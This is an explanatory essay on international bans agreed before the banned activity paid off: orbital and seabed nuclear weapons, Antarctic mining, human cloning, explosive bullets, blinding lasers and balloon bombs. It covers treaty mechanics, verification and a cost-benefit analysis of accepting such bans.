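# International bans agreed before the banned technology paid: orbital weapons, seabed weapons, Antarctic mining and human cloning

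## The four bans and how international prohibitions work

States have several times agreed on preemptive bans, which outlaw an activity before it has brought anyone a gain worth keeping. A 1967 treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty forbids them on the seabed outside a coastal zone. A 1991 agreement banned mining in Antarctica. From 1997 onwards, many governments banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child genetically almost identical to a living or dead person.

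To judge these bans, we need to know what states gave up by agreeing to them and whether the bans lasted once the outlawed activities became attractive. A government can easily keep a promise not to do something it never wanted to do, so even decades of compliance are little evidence that a ban works until the promise becomes inconvenient. Some people who want to forbid superintelligent AI, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, cite such bans as precedents, and the value of that comparison depends on the same two questions.

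### What each ban forbids

The orbital ban is Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes under its formal name, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Parties undertake not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the term is usually read to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a missile that merely crosses space on its way to a target remains legal. A bomb in orbit could have struck from directions that early-warning radars did not watch. The UN space office's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer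 space* (UNOOSA, 2025) counted 116 parties at the start of 2025. Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, bringing the total to 118, including all nine nuclear-armed states.

The Seabed Treaty forbids parties to fix weapons of mass destruction, or any launcher, store or test installation designed for them, to the seabed more than twelve miles from the coast (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Seabed Treaty*, 1971). The treaty does not restrict a coastal state within twelve miles of its own shores. Seabed weapons were attractive because a missile in an underwater silo, or on a vehicle crawling along the bottom, would have been hard to find and so to destroy. The treaty has 94 parties, including the United States, Russia, Britain, China and India. France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which also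 have nuclear weapons, never joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* lists no new party since Montenegro in 2006.

When Antarctic mining was banned, nobody had shown that the continent held oil, gas or metals in quantities worth extracting. The ban is part of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement attached to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The protocol designates Antarctica "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). Its Article 7 bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research (quoted in Australian Antarctic Program, *The Madrid Protocol*). An encyclopedia article, *Antarctic Environmental Protocol*, lists 42 parties as of 2022. They include all 29 consultative parties, the states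 that have earned a vote in decisions under the Antarctic Treaty by doing substantial research on the continent. The treaty had 58 members in April 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, so more than a dozen members, none with a vote, had probably still not accepted the mining ban.

No global treaty bans human reproductive cloning. Germany made human cloning a crime in 1990, but the subject became urgent elsewhere only in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Cloning a person might have offered a genetically related child to people who could not otherwise have one, or a genetic copy of a child who had died. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, condemned the practice in a declaration that November. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation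 of European states, opened a binding protocol against it, which about two dozen countries have since ratified. The UN General Assembly adopted another declaration in 2005. The remaining rules are national laws. Some forbid only the creation of a child, while others also forbid research cloning, which means making cloned embryos for study or for cells, with no pregnancy intended.

| Ban | Legal instrument | Dates | Parties | Checking | Exit terms |
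|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Opened for signature 27 January 1967; in force 10 October 1967 | 118 | No inspection in orbit; reciprocal visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies | One year's written notice, no reason needed |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | Seabed Treaty, Article I | Opened for signature 11 February 1971; in force 18 May 1972 | 94 | Observation by each state's own means, then consultation, agreed inspection and the UN Security Council | Three months' notice with a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it |
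| Mining in Antarctica | Madrid Protocol, Article 7 | Adopted 4 October 1991; in force 14 January 1998 | 42 (2022) | On-site inspection by observers whom consultative parties appoint | No general right to withdraw; a narrow exit if a later amendment stalls |
| Human reproductive cloning | Council of Europe protocol; UNESCO and UN declarations; national laws | Declarations 1997 and 2005; protocol opened 1998, in force 2001 | About two dozen in the protocol; no global treaty | No international inspection; national regulators and courts | About three months' notice for the protocol; elsewhere, repeal of the national law |

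### Joining, changing and leaving a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually in two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which approves the text and signals that it means to join. It then accepts the obligations by ratifying, normally after its parliament has agreed. The United States signed the Outer Space Treaty on the day it opened, 27 January 1967, and the Senate gave its unanimous consent on 25 April, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A state that missed the signing period can accede, which combines the two steps. China acceded to the treaty in 1983 and North Korea in 2009. Iran signed on the first day but never ratified, so it is not a party.

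Each ban took effect only once enough states had ratified it. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications and the Seabed Treaty twenty-two, and in both cases these had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. All three deposited their ratifications on the same day, 10 October 1967 for the Outer Space Treaty and 18 May 1972 for the Seabed Treaty, so neither superpower was bound before the other.

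The Madrid Protocol had a much higher bar, because all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had to ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on environmental protection to the Antarctic Treaty* shows that Spain ratified in July 1992 and Japan, the last, in December 1997, more than six years after the text was adopted. A treaty can also fail at ratification. In 1988 the same group of states had adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which would have regulated mining instead of banning it, but no state ever ratified it.

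Some treaties let a state join with a reservation, which exempts it from part of the text. Colombia tried something similar when it ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 2024. It declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, was Colombian territory, although Article II rules out national claims in space. Colombia presented this as an interpretation. Canada objected, in a text reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, that a statement which "purports to exclude or modify the legal effect" of a provision is a reservation whatever it is called, and that international law does not allow reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose. By November 2025 ten governments had objected, including the United States and Russia. A nuclear power that tried to exempt itself from Article IV would presumably face the same objection.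 The Madrid Protocol forbids all reservations.

The rules for amending the weapons treaties differ from those for Antarctica. A change to the Outer Space Treaty or the Seabed Treaty takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, but binds only the parties that accept it. A majority could therefore tighten the orbital ban for itself but could not impose the change on a nuclear power that refused it.

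In Antarctica no party can act alone like that. Until 2048, any change to the protocol requires the agreement of all consultative parties, according to the notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). After that date a consultative party may call a review conference, and the rules loosen slightly. A majority of parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991, must adopt an amendment, according to the text in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*. The amendment then takes effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from the 1991 group, so each of those 26 states keeps a veto. Even then, mining could not begin until a binding system for regulating it was in force. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, concludes in *Introducing the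 Protocol* that a change in 2048 is very unlikely. The mistaken belief that the ban expires that year is common enough that the parties passed a resolution to correct it, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

The Outer Space Treaty is the easiest to leave. A party notifies the depositary governments, which keep the treaty's records, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. It doesn't have to give a reason. Withdrawal from the Seabed Treaty takes only three months, but the state must tell every other party and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A party may leave the Madrid Protocol only if an amendment from a review conference has failed to take effect within three years of its adoption, and it must then wait another two years. Notice periods give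 the other parties time to respond, though perhaps less than they seem to, because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids placing a weapon in orbit but not developing one on the ground. A state could lawfully finish most of the work before giving notice. The Dutch registers show no withdrawal from any of the three treaties.

A declaration, unlike a treaty, is not legally binding. The preamble to the Outer Space Treaty recalls a UN resolution of October 1963 "calling upon States to refrain" from placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In the 1967 treaty itself, states "undertake not to" do so. The two texts cover almost the same conduct, but a government that ignored the resolution would have faced only political consequences, while one that breaks the treaty violates a legal obligation it accepted, and other parties can hold it responsible. Declarations can still help lead to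 treaties, and the 1963 resolution became part of the basis for this one. On human cloning, the UN has adopted a declaration but no treaty.

Treaties also bind governments, but the person who breaks a ban may be a private citizen. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers that case by making each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requiring it to authorise and supervise them. Few private firms could put a nuclear weapon in orbit. With cloning, the likely offender is a doctor or a clinic, and an international ban does not bind either until a parliament makes it criminal law.

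### How states check on one another

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others obey it. It matters most between rivals, because a state that expects to detect cheating early can accept a limit without trusting the other side. Verification also gives states less reason to cheat if they expect to be caught.

Some checks require the other side's cooperation, because inspectors must visit a site or governments must hand over information. A state can do the rest alone, using photographic satellites, radars and telescopes that track objects in orbit, and underwater microphones. Diplomats call these tools "national technical means". A state can use them without permission, even against a hostile government, but they are less able to show what is inside an object. For example, a radar can track a satellite for years without revealing whether it carries a camera or a warhead.

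The Outer Space Treaty gives states almost no means of checking for orbital weapons beyond what they can see for themselves. The Arms Control Association's summary page, *Outer Space Treaty*, lists no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the UN, the public and scientists about space activities. According to the FAA's copy of the treaty, a state must do this only as far as it finds "feasible and practicable". Article XII lets other parties visit stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but no such right exists for satellites in Earth orbit, where an orbital bomb would be.

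The Seabed Treaty has a fuller procedure for checking compliance. Any party may observe what others do on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone, using its own equipment or another state's, as long as it does not interfere. If it sees something suspicious, it must consult the state responsible. If doubts persist, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned agree on further steps, which may include inspecting the object. The NTI text also covers objects whose owner cannot be identified. The suspicious party first asks states in the region, and may then inspect on its own initiative, inviting them to take part. The last resort is the Security Council, which is an obvious weakness because the parties best able to put a missile on the ocean floor, the United States, Russia, Britain and China, can each veto a resolution.

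Antarctica has by far the strongest inspection arrangement. Consultative parties may send observers at any time to any station, installation or ship unloading there, and they use this right. The United States carried out inspections in January 2026, and the communiqué of that year's treaty meeting, reprinted by the World and Japan Database (2026), lists Australian, Chinese and Indian stations among the sites. Mining is also well suited to inspection because a working mine needs heavy equipment, fuel and shipping on a continent with few people and few places to land. Prospecting is harder to judge because a geological survey can be equally useful to science and to a future mining company.

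A cloned pregnancy would need only a laboratory, donated eggs and a willing mother, and the child would look like any other. Proving that the child was a clone would require comparing its DNA with that of the person copied. No international body has the right to demand such a test, so detection depends on national regulators, colleagues who report what they have seen, or a cloner who wants publicity.

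## What counts as banning something before it pays

The definition of a preemptive ban has to consider what an activity is worth as well as whether anyone can do it. Writers often describe early bans as bans on things that did not yet exist. That fits human cloning but not orbital weapons, because by 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could both build nuclear warheads and put heavy objects into orbit. They lacked a good reason to combine the two.

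### Three thresholds

An activity is demonstrated once someone makes it work, even if only in a laboratory or on a test range. A state or firm can deploy it once it works reliably, at a useful scale and in the conditions where it would matter. It has a positive payoff, and so is worth deploying, once its advantage over the best permitted substitute exceeds its costs. A substitute is another way to reach the same end, such as a submarine-launched missile instead of a bomb in orbit.

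An activity is feasible if people could carry it out with means that exist or nearly exist, whether or not they have a reason to. A ban adopted after the activity becomes feasible can therefore still be preemptive, as long as nobody has yet made a gain from it worth keeping.

In 1967 orbital weapons were close to deployable, but missiles on land and in submarines already did the same job. The missiles for seabed weapons existed in 1971, but submarines could carry them just as well and could also move. In Antarctica, companies could have borrowed methods from Arctic mines and oil fields, but nobody had shown that these would work at scale on a continent covered in ice, or had found a deposit worth mining. When the international declarations on human cloning began in 1997, scientists had cloned a sheep but not a person. Germany's law dates from 1990, before the sheep was cloned. Nobody knew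 whether a cloned child would offer parents anything that donated eggs or sperm could not.

Only the cloning bans clearly came before the activity was feasible, while all four came before it paid.

Scholars of weapons law use a related term, *ex ante* regulation, for attempts to control a weapon that does not yet exist or that armies have not yet used extensively. The two definitions usually agree, but a weapon can benefit a state without being used extensively. The United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945 and no state has used one in war since, so a treaty abolishing them tomorrow might count as *ex ante* regulation on a literal reading. It would not be a preemptive ban, because nine governments believe these weapons already benefit them by deterring attack. *Ex ante* regulation also covers only weapons, not mining or cloning.

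Whether a technology has paid off is harder to observe than whether it has been used. Governments keep their estimates secret, and they have reasons to exaggerate a weapon's value while buying it and to understate it after giving it up. A state's signature on a ban can't be taken as proof that the technology hadn't paid off, since every ban would then count as preemptive. Better evidence comes from what states spent, what they fielded and what they resisted giving up. Two weapons bans show how much this evidence can establish.

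### Explosive bullets, 1868

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces the explosive bullet to 1863, when Russian engineers designed one to destroy ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to burst on soft tissue as well, including the human body. Armies also fired explosive bullets to judge distances in the mountains. The use of these bullets against people reportedly prompted Tsar Alexander II to call the conference that produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The nineteen states that joined renounced the use, in wars among themselves, of any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried "fulminating or inflammable substances".

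When a ban on blinding lasers took effect in 1998, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it the first since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield, in a press release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). This implies that explosive bullets were also banned before deployment, but according to Watts, they already existed and had seen some use.

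The declaration still comes close to being a preemptive ban, because exploding bullets were thought to add little against soldiers. An ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of the fight, and the prevailing view at the conference was that one exploding inside the body only increased the suffering. The weight limit exempted artillery shells, which armies valued far more. Russia, which had developed the new bullet, proposed giving it up. According to Watts, some historians suspect that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford. If so, the bullet would have left Russia worse off once its rivals had it too. The bullet did have some value against ammunition wagons, so the ban was preemptive for its use against people and less clearly so for its use against equipment.

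That difference mattered later. By the early 1920s, draft rules for air warfare allowed explosive projectiles "by or against aircraft". Several states later fielded exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds for use against lightly armoured vehicles. These rounds weigh far less than 400 grams, but the states argued that the declaration did not cover rounds designed to damage equipment. The ICRC holds that customary law, which binds states through their general practice even without a treaty, forbids firing explosive bullets at people. The United States rejects a rule that broad. Watts thinks it safest to say that custom covers only rounds designed or used to explode on contact with human tissue. The prohibition has therefore lasted best where explosive bullets never had much military use, and it gave way where new targets made them useful.

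The payoff from a weapon can differ from state to state. Expanding or "dum-dum" bullets flatten inside the body without exploding. Most governments at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 favoured banning them, but Britain objected that it needed them in its colonial wars. The bullets already paid for Britain, and it did not join the ban until 1907. Even then, the rule applied only to wars among the parties, so it did not cover colonial wars.

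### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a strong enough beam can permanently damage the retina. Sweden proposed a ban on lasers meant to blind as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who worked on the negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states opposed the 1986 proposal and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

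The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead, so one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. Human Rights Watch, which joined the campaign later, answered that this was a false choice, since a newly blinded soldier would be easier to shoot. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken for a ban at preparatory talks, and only the United States opposed any ban.

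That spring, blinding laser weapons were close to being sold. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed one major use as "to injure or dizzy (sic) the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck believes these developments helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a distant prospect.

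The United States reversed course in five weeks. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) records that on 31 August 1995 the United States approved a $16.8 million contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers and some training units, as the first part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and endorsed negotiations for a ban. The Army told the Roanoke Times on 20 September that this did not affect its plans, because it classed its laser as a weapon against optical equipment. On 5 October, during the treaty conference in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme.

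Officials gave conflicting reasons for ruling out the laser weapon. A Pentagon spokesman said it had little value and needed a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. An Army manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the public stigma attached to laser weapons. If the spokesman was right, the United States gave up almost nothing under the ban, but the manager's account implies that the Army lost something it wanted.

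Most of the evidence supports the spokesman. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding any. It had sent two types to the Gulf War in 1991 and used neither. Watts adds that a laser needs a clear line of sight, as a rifle does, and reaches few targets that other weapons cannot. Its main advantage is that gravity and wind do not bend the beam. The weapon's value would also have fallen as it spread. *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a Human Rights Watch memorandum, quotes a forecast by experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting that the richer countries would keep a monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch wanted the laser ban to serve as a model, but it conceded in the same memorandum that these weapons would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare".

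The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which the conference adopted on 13 October 1995, is narrow. It bans states from using laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, or transferring them to anyone, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. When states use other lasers, they must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people. The protocol exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate military uses of lasers, including use against optical equipment.

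This exemption is the protocol's weakest point. A laser fired at a camera may damage only the camera, but one fired at binoculars passes through the lenses into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and that the exemption does not cover it, although this is not explicit in the text. The protocol also allows states to make and store the banned weapons. Ten states wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would need verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about compliance also lapsed.

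The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons came into force on 30 July 1998. Watts counted 104 parties in July 2015, and Wikipedia's article on the protocol gives 109 for April 2018. China, Russia and the United States have joined. Iran, Egypt and both Koreas were among the states that had not joined by 2015.

Human Rights Watch's claim that year that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict is doubtful. Its own 1995 report quoted a US military intelligence assessment that laser eye injuries were "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relates an ICRC account of an American soldier who lost the sight of one eye in 1991 after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. Britain also put a laser "dazzle sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it.

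Engineers had already demonstrated blinding lasers when states agreed to ban them, and at least one army was weeks away from producing them in small numbers. The weapon may even have been used by then. But the ban appears to have come before any army gained much from one, so it counts as preemptive, and states gave up little by agreeing to it.

### Moratoriums, cancelled programmes and later bans

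A moratorium stops an activity for a limited time. The 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons ran for five years. When a moratorium expires, the states that want to keep the restriction have to win agreement again, whereas under a permanent ban the states that want to lift it must persuade the others or leave the treaty. A moratorium is therefore easier to accept, but it can lapse just as the activity begins to pay.

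A government can also give up a weapon on its own. In December 1983 the US Army ended work on C-CLAW, a close-combat laser that would have blinded optical sensors such as tank periscopes from 1.6 kilometres away and could also have blinded soldiers. According to NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled*, the project had apparently lost out when the Army ranked its research priorities. The decision bound no other country, and by 1995 the Army was buying a different laser. The October 1995 cancellation was also a national decision, but a treaty text followed eight days later, and other governments could hold the United States to it once the country joined.

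States that value a weapon are harder to win over to a ban once the weapon is in use. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Armies used them widely in the Second World War and have used them in at least 33 other conflicts, according to Watts. A convention banned them in 2008 and had 93 parties by mid-2015, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan were not among them. The US Department of Defense defended the weapons as having "clear military utility".

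The Vienna conference of 1995 offers a closer comparison because the same delegates considered both kinds of weapon. They met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies had used for decades, and lasers were a side issue. They finished the laser protocol in three weeks but failed to agree on mines, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also records. Talks on mines continued into the following May. However, mines differed from lasers in more than timing, because they were also far more useful to armies.

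### The risk of banning the wrong thing

If bans are easiest before anyone depends on the activity, governments have a reason to act as early as they can. Kumst's *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* describes a proposal that German researchers developed in the late 1990s. Boards of scientists would monitor civilian and military research, identify possible weapons and assess their dangers before armed forces wanted them. But governments also know least about what a technology will become at that early stage.

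A rule written too early may ban things that turn out to be harmless or useful, or fail to ban things that do the same damage by other means. The 1868 declaration did both. It banned explosive rounds below a certain weight, including ones that states later wanted to fire at aircraft and vehicles, but it did not ban expanding bullets, which caused similar wounds without exploding.

*To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published in Just Security, calls the laser protocol over-inclusive and argues that such treaties freeze a technological "snapshot in time". An army can lawfully burn a soldier to death with a laser but not blind one, even though medicine may learn to restore sight. The article also cites the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that disable themselves after a set period along with those that stay live for decades. It proposes regulating a weapon's effects instead of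 its design.

In the laser talks, the ICRC first proposed to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but governments turned this down. Several states would accept only a rule about lasers, and Britain and the United States worried that even a general rule on using lasers to blind would expose soldiers to war crimes charges if a range-finder hurt someone's eyes. Sweden had argued in 1994 that general principles are not enough when states need a definite answer about whether a new weapon is legal. A rule about a specific device becomes outdated sooner, but states find it easier to sign because they can see what they are giving up.

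The laser protocol may also be too narrow. It covers only permanent blindness, so it doesn't ban "dazzlers", lasers that are supposed to impair sight temporarily. The day before the protocol came into force, Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon appeared to be turning some of its earlier blinding lasers into dazzlers. The two kinds of laser are hard to separate because a beam that dazzles at long range will blind at a shorter one.

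Defenders of early bans reply that states can revise them, and some scholars add that even a failed rule gives later negotiators something to build on. The history of bullets offers some support. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets, which St Petersburg had not covered, 31 years later, and states subsequently loosened the rule on explosive bullets in practice. The Vienna conference also listed matters to revisit, including production, stockpiling, compliance and the definition of blindness.

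The parties have still not amended the laser protocol. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a change. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (November 2025) describes states preventing substantive debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented the convention's November 2026 review conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

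Making a preemptive ban easier to revise would also be risky, because the ban has to hold when the activity starts to pay, which is when some parties will be most eager to call it outdated. But the vetoes that protect the Antarctic mining ban would make a badly drafted rule just as hard to change.

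## What accepting a ban costs

A government deciding whether to accept a ban weighs what it would lose against what it would gain. The losses tend to be small while the banned activity is far from practical and to grow as it becomes more feasible, so a state may later regret signing a ban that once seemed to require it to give up almost nothing.

### Losses and gains

A state that accepts a ban gives up any benefit it would have gained from the banned activity. It may also have to restrict similar activities, pay for inspections and reveal secrets to inspectors. Accepting the ban sets a precedent that others may use against the state on a subject it cares about more.

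In return, the ban binds the state's rivals. It also saves the money that the state would have spent on hedging research, which is research into something it may not want, in case a rival gets it first. And it may improve the state's reputation. A government that cared about nothing else would accept the ban if

**F + D + V + P < B + H + R**

- F is the forgone payoff.
- D is the damage to nearby activities.
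- V is the burden of verification.
- P is the cost of an unwelcome precedent.
- B is the gain from binding rivals.
- H is the saving on hedging research.
- R is the gain in reputation.

Nobody can measure most of these terms, so the inequality is only useful for sorting a government's reasons and seeing how they change over time.

The forgone value, F, depends on how likely the activity is to succeed and how long success would take. If success would be worth W, has probability p and would take t years, then F = pW / (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate.

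In an invented example, an activity would be worth 50 to a state if it worked, but the state thinks it has only a 10% chance of working, in 20 years' time. The 10% chance reduces the 50 to 5, and discounting at 5% a year divides that by about 2.65, so the activity is worth about 1.9 today. If engineers then make progress and the state expects a 90% chance of success in two years, the activity is worth about 41. Accepting a ban would now mean giving up more than twenty times as much, even though the activity would be no more useful if it worked.

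If a weapon probably won't work for 20 years, a state gives up less by accepting a ban, but it also gains less from binding its rivals, because the weapon isn't much of a threat in their hands either. Early on, both the loss and the gain may be close to zero, so a modest objection about inspection or precedent can decide whether the state accepts the ban.

The same ban can also burden one state much more than another, because states have different substitutes for what is banned. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France had large navies that could seize those vessels instead. The United States had a small navy and regarded privateers as an auxiliary fleet (Royse, *Aerial Bombardment*, 1928). It refused to join unless the other powers also made all private property at sea immune from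 capture, which would have compensated it for the loss of privateers.

### How exit clauses limit the loss

If a state can leave a ban, it gives up the payoff only until it has left and caught up. The table extends the invented example, assuming that the payoff comes all at once and that, without the ban, the state would have received it on the expected date.

| Invented case | Loss if the ban is permanent | Loss if leaving delays the payoff by one year | Loss if leaving delays it by five years |
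|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, in 20 years | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 90% chance, in 2 years | 41 | 1.9 | 8.8 |

A state with its hardware ready would face a delay of roughly one year, the notice period for leaving the Outer Space Treaty. For a state that stopped its research when it signed, the delay would be closer to five years. The Madrid Protocol is much harder to leave, so its parties are closer to a permanent loss.

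An easy exit also makes the ban less valuable, because rivals can leave too. A state that relies on a rival's promise may therefore keep up some of the research the ban was supposed to make unnecessary. The figures also exclude the damage that withdrawing does to a state's reputation, and the possibility that a rival uses the delay to get ahead.

### Nearby activities and inspection

Separability is how well a ban can stop one activity without restricting others that states or firms value. Bombers were hard to separate from civilian aircraft. In 1926 and 1927 a League of Nations commission tried to prepare limits on air forces. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes how the talks ran into difficulty because countries could convert civilian aircraft to military use. Limits on air forces alone would have favoured countries with large civil aviation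 industries, but limiting civil aircraft too would have restricted a growing business.

The delegates also disagreed about how to measure air power. Some proposed total engine horsepower, some the weight a fleet could lift, and others the number of personnel. According to Ford, a former US arms control official, each government promoted the measure that suited its own air force best. The talks produced no agreement on limits.

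Negotiators can reduce a ban's damage to related activities by exempting them. The Seabed Treaty, for example, lets navies place sensors on the ocean floor to detect submarines. But exemptions can make evasion easier. If a ban on bombers exempts civil aircraft that engineers can turn into bombers in a few weeks, it gives a state little protection from its rivals.

Poor separability also makes verification more burdensome, because inspectors must visit factories and airfields that do mostly innocent work. A state can avoid this burden by accepting a ban without inspection, but it then gains less because it can't be sure its rivals are obeying. Ford says the United States has long sought arms control only where it can probably verify the limits and expects the other side to comply. He doubts rules on autonomous weapons could meet either condition, and warns that some governments propose limits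 that would mainly restrict opponents who take legal obligations seriously.

The gain in reputation can also lead governments into negotiations they have little faith in. In Ford's account, the interwar disarmament talks continued after they had become much less useful, partly because leaders in the main democracies feared looking hostile to arms limits.

### When nobody knows who will win

A ban prevents a state from either gaining an advantage or falling behind. Which of these matters more depends on the state's chances in a race.

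In another invented example, two states could compete to build a weapon. The winner would gain 50, the loser would lose 50, and each would spend 10 on the race. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, the possible gain and loss cancel out, and each expects to end up 10 worse off. Both should prefer a ban, which leaves them at zero.

If both states know that one has a 90% chance of winning, the favourite expects to gain 30 from racing and the other expects to lose 50. The favourite will therefore refuse a ban that the other state badly wants. In this example, a state does better by racing than by accepting the ban if its chance of winning is above 60%.

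Early negotiation therefore helps both because a distant payoff is worth less and because governments are less likely to know which of them would win. However, ignorance can also make them overconfident. If each state in the example puts its own chance of winning at 70%, both will race, although they can't both be right.

A deal may still be possible when one state is clearly more likely to win the race. The race costs the two states 20 between them, so both would be better off if the likely loser paid the likely winner between 30 and 50 to accept a ban. The United States demanded this kind of compensation in 1856. Such bargains are difficult because the states have to agree on the odds and find something suitable to trade.

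If a state expects to lose from a weapon, the weapon's usefulness is a reason to ban it. Sometimes that state is the strongest one, which has the most to lose from a change in how wars are fought. The American inventor Robert Fulton, who had first offered his submarine to Napoleon, signed a contract with the British government in 1804. In October 1805 he blew up a brig in a demonstration before the prime minister, William Pitt. Six days later Britain destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and Fulton received no more support. Earl St Vincent complained that Pitt had been a fool to support a kind of warfare that "they who commanded the seas did not want", according to a naval officer's introduction to Royse's book.

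Britain could stop paying Fulton, but other countries could still build submarines. Watts finds that dominant powers made many attempts to use law against weapons that threatened their position, and that few if any worked. Because such a weapon is useful, the leading power has a reason to propose a ban and other countries have a reason to refuse it.

### Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar methods. An ordinary balloon was almost useless for this because it drifted with the wind. Austria had sent small balloons carrying bombs towards Venice in 1849, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Royse found no record of any bombing experiments between some trials in 1854 and the conference.

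Engineers were already working on better aircraft. Two French officers had flown a steerable, electrically driven airship in 1884, and Count Zeppelin was building his first airship in Germany. In the United States, Samuel Langley had flown a steam-driven model aeroplane for about three quarters of a mile in 1896. The US Army had since given him $50,000 to build one that could carry a person.

A sub-commission voted for the permanent ban anyway. Captain William Crozier, an American military delegate, then argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were proposing to ban permanently. He said a steerable airship might concentrate destruction on important points and might even bring victory. He proposed limiting the ban to five years, and France and Britain supported him. The Russian delegate wanted at least ten years but accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

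Because the ban lasted only five years, states gave up almost nothing by accepting it. In Royse's judgement, no progress in aeronautics could have changed the military balance in that time. Its other terms also constrained them little. The magazine Cabinet (2003) notes that the declaration had no provision for inspection or enforcement. The declaration restricted only the use of bombs, so armies could go on developing airships. According to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, it applied only in wars between its parties. Britain was the only European great power that didn't sign.

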